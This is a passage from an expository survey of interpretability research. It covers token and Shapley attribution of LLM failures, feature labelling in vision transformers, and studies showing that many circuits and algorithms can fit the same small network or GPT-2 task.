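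In the token scores, "First" had a large positive value, while the brackets in the prompt and the word "brackets" had substantial negative ones. These scores identify the competing influences but don't explain why one won by so much. (AttnLRP scores need not add up exactly to the difference in logits, so adding them would not settle the matter.)

According to the graph, the two influences grew at similar rates through the early layers. At layer 16, the bracket's score rose from 6.72 to 14.0 in absolute value, overtaking "First", as earlier words, including "brackets such as", contributed to it. After that, "First" made large contributions to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the bracket made large ones at layers 22 and 24. The contributions from "First" were larger in total.

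This account locates the competition in particular layers but explains little about the algorithm. The model may have continued copying the prompt, as induction heads do, or it may have misidentified where the request ended. The graph's nodes are too coarse to distinguish these possibilities, and Tan and colleagues did not change any of them to see whether the answer would change.

The coarse nodes are a greater problem in mathematics. In one MATH failure, the smallest model wrote $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ and continued with 0, although the next digit should be 1. Every number in the expression matters to the result, so token scores can't show where the calculation failed. Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors need analysis at the level of individual neurons.

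### How much the token scores establish

Tan and colleagues also tested the scores on 60 failures from all four benchmarks. They masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

| Method used to rank the tokens | Average number masked | Cases in which the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

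On average, masking fewer than two tokens was therefore enough to change the model's choice, which suggests a practical way to find the part of a prompt that needs rewriting. Tan and colleagues call this a fix, but the test only requires the choice to change, and the new one could also be wrong. They also do not report how many tokens one would have to mask if choosing at random. The comparison with the gradient is more informative, because both rankings were tested the same way and the gradient's required masking about twice as many tokens.

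They then ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures of the smallest one. The larger models corrected most of them, and their token scores were more negative. This is partly true by definition, because the scores divide up the wrong token's lead, which is negative when a model prefers the right token. More interestingly, the scores of the instruction itself, such as the ban on commas, clearly counted against the error in the larger models but not in the smallest.

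The comparison between token scores and graphs has several limits. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than leading models. People also had to judge whether a heatmap or graph explained a failure. Two annotators initially agreed on the outcome in 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases. Tan and colleagues built graphs only when token scores had failed, so their results do not show how often a graph alone would have been enough.

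### Shapley values for models behind an interface

AttnLRP requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies do not give users of closed models. Shapley values only require running the model on altered prompts. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the machine learning newsletter Mindful Modeler, argues that such methods remain practical, whereas mechanistic interpretability has not delivered much for people who use language models.

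The post treats a language model as a classifier that chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary, with the words of the prompt as its features. A feature can also be larger than a word. One can swap a whole place name of several tokens for another, which keeps the sentence plausible, or include or leave out whole paragraphs. A GAIA2 prompt of 12,000 tokens would need some grouping of this kind.

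The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. By the post's estimate, explaining one output token takes at least a couple of hundred runs of the model, so explaining a six-token answer one token at a time would take more than a thousand. Some closed models also don't provide probabilities, so users can record only whether the top answer changes, which gives much rougher scores.

The argument is sound for questions about reliance, especially when the features are passages that a user could edit. But Shapley values are still limited, because they can be equal for models that respond in opposite ways to the same small change. If only a few passages are suspect, deleting each one and rerunning the model takes less compute and is easier to interpret.

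### What a neuron or feature responds to

Component attribution can also find misleading cues and offers a way to remove them without retraining. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it on a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. They traced sparse features for seven ImageNet classes in which earlier researchers had found misleading cues. The "freight car" class, for example, depended on features for containers, wheels and graffiti, because freight cars in ImageNet photographs often have graffiti.

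They then ablated the misleading feature in each class. The model became better at distinguishing real members of the class from images that contained only the cue. Its score on a standard measure, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers had found each feature from the circuit for a single image, but they already knew which classes had a problem.

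They could recognise the graffiti feature only by looking at images. Inside the network it is feature number 2371 in layer 9, and its activation is just a number. A component's meaning comes from the inputs that activate it and from its effects on later components and the output. Labelling the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise required reading the texts that activated them. People therefore need evidence about inputs to understand the results of component attribution.

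Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, combined the two kinds of credit in one method. It modifies layer-wise relevance propagation as follows:

1. Start from the score for a class, such as "dog", and pass credit back to a chosen layer.
2. Keep the credit of one channel in that layer, a group of neurons that look for the same pattern at every position, and discard the rest.
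3. Pass the remaining credit back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for that channel alone.
4. Add up the heatmap to get the channel's contribution to the prediction.
5. Find other images in which the same channel contributed most to a prediction, and show the parts of them that mattered.

In the toy table for the sentence about Mary and John, an ordinary heatmap corresponds to the total for each word, and a heatmap for one channel corresponds to a single column. Channel heatmaps can therefore separate positive and negative influences that cancel in the totals. The reference images in the last step do not have to be the ones that activate the channel most strongly, because a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction.

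Achtibat and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether their colour or their shape mattered, and such maps highlight the head or upper body of almost any bird. The separate heatmaps and reference images revealed channels for red spots, black eyes, dots and stripes. The dotted texture, mainly on the body, was the most relevant feature for the prediction. The red-spot channel also contributed at a red stripe in the tail. The researchers named the channels based on their own reading of the reference images.

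In a vision transformer, the position of an active feature may not show what activated it, because attention mixes information from distant patches. A feature may be active at a patch of sky because of an animal elsewhere in the picture. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, therefore treat a feature's activation as the output to be explained and attribute it to the pixels. They label the feature with the resulting map instead of the patch where it is active. They then connect labelled features across layers and find that integrated gradients gives the most faithful connection scores. The reliability of the labels depends on the input attribution used to make them.

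A saliency map can also be correct without settling what a feature represents. In *SALVE* (2025), the map for one vision transformer feature highlights a church, and the map for another highlights a springer spaniel. The features could represent those objects, but they could also represent stonework or fur. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found pairs of features that are active on nearly the same pixels but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is.

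Their solution is to change the feature and look at the result. If $h$ is the network's representation of a patch, $z_k$ the activation of feature $k$, and $w_k$ its direction in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the edited representation is

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. A separate network then turns the edited representations back into an image, so a person can see what changed.

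To test whether this helps, Gu and colleagues gave a language model evidence about a feature, then asked it which of two similar new images activated the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy for features of DINOv3, an image model, on three of their four datasets.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
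| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| High activation and edited images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| High and low activation | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The edited images helped a little with birds and cars, where the categories differ in fine details, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Adding images with low activation helped more on all three datasets. Even with all three kinds of image, the language model chose incorrectly about a quarter of the time.

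## Many circuits and many algorithms for one small network

Input scores that depend only on a network's function cannot identify its algorithm. Component scores depend on the network's internals, but one set of scores can still fit two algorithms. For example, two networks that used different algorithms to return the larger of two numbers had matching ablation scores at one input. But researchers can check a proposed algorithm against the results of many interventions, and in a small enough network they can also check every alternative.

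Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on logic functions such as exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A statistical model is identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters. Méloux and colleagues asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour passes the field's tests.

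### Finding a circuit or proposing an algorithm

Some researchers first find a circuit and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did for the sentence about Mary and John. Others write down a candidate algorithm and then search the network for units that hold the algorithm's intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues call these strategies "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

To test a circuit, they ran it without the network's other neurons and connections, and called it perfect if it made no mistakes. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron in the circuit and divides the neuron's activations into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1. The interpretation is valid if these 0s and 1s agree with the gates at every step.

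Researchers test a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which they predict the result beforehand. Suppose the units $U$ of a network $N$ might hold the variable $V$ of an algorithm $H$.

1. Choose two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$.
2. Run the network and the algorithm on $s$, and save the values of $U$ and $V$.
3. Run both on $b$, overwriting $U$ and $V$ with the saved values.
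4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

With $n$ possible inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\left[H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{U \leftarrow U(s)}(b)\right]$$

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes this as having "the same counterfactual behavior". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that the claim is always relative to an alignment. The alignment specifies which units hold each variable and how to translate their activations into the variable's values.

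Two hand-built networks show what the test can do. For inputs of 0 or 1, both compute exclusive or, if we count any output above one half as 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
P &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) \\
Q &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)
\end{aligned}$$

The first unit of P is positive when at least one input is on, and the second only when both are, so P seems to compute "at least one, but not both". To test this, we copy the second unit's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0). The same change in the algorithm makes "at least one" and "both" true, so it returns 0. P's output falls from 1 to −1, which also counts as 0. P agrees with the algorithm for all 16 pairs of inputs, whichever of the two units we copy.

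Q cannot be running this algorithm, because both of its hidden units are 0 for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), so its hidden layer does not encode whether both inputs are on. Testing P and Q on the four possible inputs cannot distinguish them, but interchange interventions can.

### Every explanation of an exclusive-or network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or. They report the following counts for two of these networks.

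| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Valid interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Candidate algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms with perfect IIA | 2 | 4 |
| Locations where they fit | 159 | 12 |

Some of these explanations differ only in name. Of the four algorithms that fit the second network, one computes "not both, and at least one", and another computes "neither 'both' nor 'none'". These two use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The other two are also equivalent to each other, and differ from the first two only by a redundant check that at least one input is on, so the four algorithms reduce to two.

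Some of the interpretations are also near-duplicates. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and four of them assign the same gates to three of the five neurons. These four differ only in how the other two neurons would respond to combinations that never occur in ordinary runs, such as "both inputs are on" together with "both inputs are off". Such runs therefore can't distinguish the four, but an interchange intervention can create one of these combinations.

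Other interpretations of this circuit conflict. In one, the output reverses the value of one neuron in the second hidden layer and ignores that neuron's neighbour. In another, the neighbour already holds the answer and the output copies it. Both pass the consistency test, but they differ on where the network computes its answer.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower limits because the search skipped the densest circuits.

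It is uncertain how far this extends to large models. The last few layers of a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 perfect circuits. But training a small network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A network that performs more tasks may have less spare capacity for alternatives.

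Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation need not be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that serves the purpose. Classical mechanics likewise has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions. They doubt that researchers who want a unique explanation can get one just by choosing the smallest circuit, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different account. They suggest that an explanation should include reasons for what it leaves out and be tested against several criteria.

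### When the translation can be arbitrarily complex

In the exclusive-or networks, each variable had to occupy its own neurons. Larger networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use distributed alignment search, which learns a reversible map $\varphi$ that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. An interchange intervention then swaps some coordinates and converts the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$. Usually $\varphi$ is linear, in effect a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

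Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. They mainly assume that every layer retains all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces it. A complicated enough map can then compute the algorithm's variables from the input and set the activations to produce the algorithm's answer. In that case, a perfect score is due to the map and is little evidence about the network.

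They also trained such maps on Pythia language models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. In a model with 410 million parameters, a complex map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training, even when the model's weights were still random. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The complex map also fitted smaller models that never learned the task.

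Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. This is a practical reason to use only linear maps, but it does not prove that networks encode variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they encode some in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

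Their theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will find the map or that the map will work on new inputs. In a smaller experiment on comparing pairs of vectors, an algorithm that copied the first vector stayed near 50% with every kind of map they tried. They attribute this to the maps' limited capacity.

### Equal accuracy with different numbers of heads

Models also differ in how many components they need to carry an answer. He and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from one another only in random seed. They used pairs of prompts that repeat different names and so have different answers. They copied the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last word from one prompt to the other, then checked whether the model switched to the first prompt's answer.

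| Model | Accuracy on the task | Success of the best pair of heads | Success of the best set of up to three | Heads needed for more than 90% | Heads needed for more than 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
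| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

Accuracy does not predict the number of heads a model needs, which also depends on the threshold. All five seed models need two heads at 90% and differ only at 95%. In one of them, the number needed at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%. Accuracy does not predict the number in newer models either. Three Qwen2.5 models that recall capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy need three, two and three heads, in order of size.

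In these experiments, the smallest set of heads was unique. In each seed model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs met the criterion at the 90% threshold. This criterion is narrower than the one Méloux and colleagues used, since it concerns only whole heads at the last word. It shows where the information is but not how the model computed it.

He and colleagues also give a general condition for when experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism $\theta$. Let $P^a_\theta$ be the distribution of results from experiment $a$, let $w_a$ be the share of trials spent on it, and let $\theta'$ range over the mechanisms for which the claim is false. The condition depends on

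$$D^* = \max_w\, \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \text{KL}\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

where KL measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, establishing the claim with error rate $\alpha$ takes at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average.

Their recurrent network and feed-forward chain have the same output probabilities after two time steps, so input-output trials at that delay have a $D^*$ of zero for any claim that is true of only one of the two. Recording one interior unit makes $D^*$ positive. The networks behave differently at other delays, so input-output trials at those delays could also separate this particular pair.

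### Different parts of a model that each produce the answer

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They looked for small sets of connections that could name the recipient of the gift with every other connection set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. Both were right 100% of the time, although they shared only 96 connections. Only 11 connections were common to a set of 20 circuits.

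Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several working mechanisms for the task during normal operation, but their own control casts doubt on this. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet the remaining network performs at about chance level. The second circuit's success in isolation is therefore weak evidence that the intact model relies on it.

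The smallest circuit found raises the same doubt. Its three connections run from the input through the first MLP layer and attention head 10.7 to the output, and it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. In this circuit the head has no information to guide its attention, so it should attend equally to every word. It would then lower the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once. If this explanation is right, the circuit penalises the more frequent name, while the full model depends mainly on heads that copy "Mary".

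Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues found that a stricter criterion made the circuits more alike. The smallest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they only had to score the right name above the wrong one, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Different groups of neurons can also have the same effect. The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how many neurons such a change requires in smaller models, using about ten two-step questions per model. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096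 subsets of the 12.

| Model | Questions where all 12 changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where separate subsets each did | Fewest neurons for the *Lion King* question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never changed the answer. Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where its original lead was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

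Another experiment shows that ablation alone can be misleading. Setting 12 neurons in a small Qwen model to zero reduced its lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they held information about the particular city.

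### Different circuits with one mechanism

Two circuits may consist of different connections and still compute the answer in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger.

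The differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. The connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Activations could also be swapped between runs on rare and common words without making the answer wrong. Repeated searches with the same kind of words also produced different circuits, so some of the differences come from the search itself.

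To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In the six models where ablation had already shown that the rules used different components, the tests found differences in both structure and function. The tests could miss an advantage smaller than 1 to 3 percentage points in accuracy, and they do not cover differences between token positions or between features inside one component.

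This is a good reason not to count every new circuit as a new algorithm. It does not fully answer Chen and colleagues, who searched specifically for circuits with little in common. But the 11 connections shared by all 20 of their circuits alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, which suggests that these circuits also share a common core. Chen and colleagues reply that their search could avoid even the three most important connections when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks.

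Another approach compares mechanisms without describing them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They approximate this by altering parts of a model outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether the altered model's activations are closer to those of the original than to those of a second model. The score is 1 if this comparison cannot distinguish the two models and 0 if it always can.

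On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average score was at least 0.73 within each of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. If a small model is equivalent to a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. However, the method requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, which is difficult if a model has many valid circuits. It also compares activations by how well a linear map converts one set into the other, so it depends on an assumption about how models encode information.

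### Assumptions that turn a circuit into an algorithm

Lin and Liu argue in *Position* that researchers should state such assumptions openly, as economists do when they make causal claims. They propose that a paper state whether its claim is causal and what would establish it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. Researchers who use activation patching assume, among other things, that the circuit includes every path that matters and that the patch does not activate a normally dormant path. Those who use causal abstraction assume that the search has found a real alignment rather than a statistical accident.

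None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Two people assessed a further sample of 30 papers and also found no such section, but they read only titles and abstracts, which cannot show whether a paper has one.

Internal interventions can distinguish algorithms that no input-output test can. But a set of scores or a circuit can be read as an algorithm only under assumptions about which units may hold a variable, how they may encode it, and how much detail the description should include. Stating these assumptions does not make the explanation unique, but it shows which choices the conclusion depends on.

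Even the hand-built network P needs such a rule. Interchange interventions rule out the algorithm Q uses, but they don't determine what P's first unit represents. The unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2, so it could stand for "at least one input is on" or for the number of inputs that are on. Both descriptions correctly predict the results of all 16 interchanges. The unit represents "at least one" under a rule that variables may have only two values, and the number under a rule that every distinct activation must have its own meaning.
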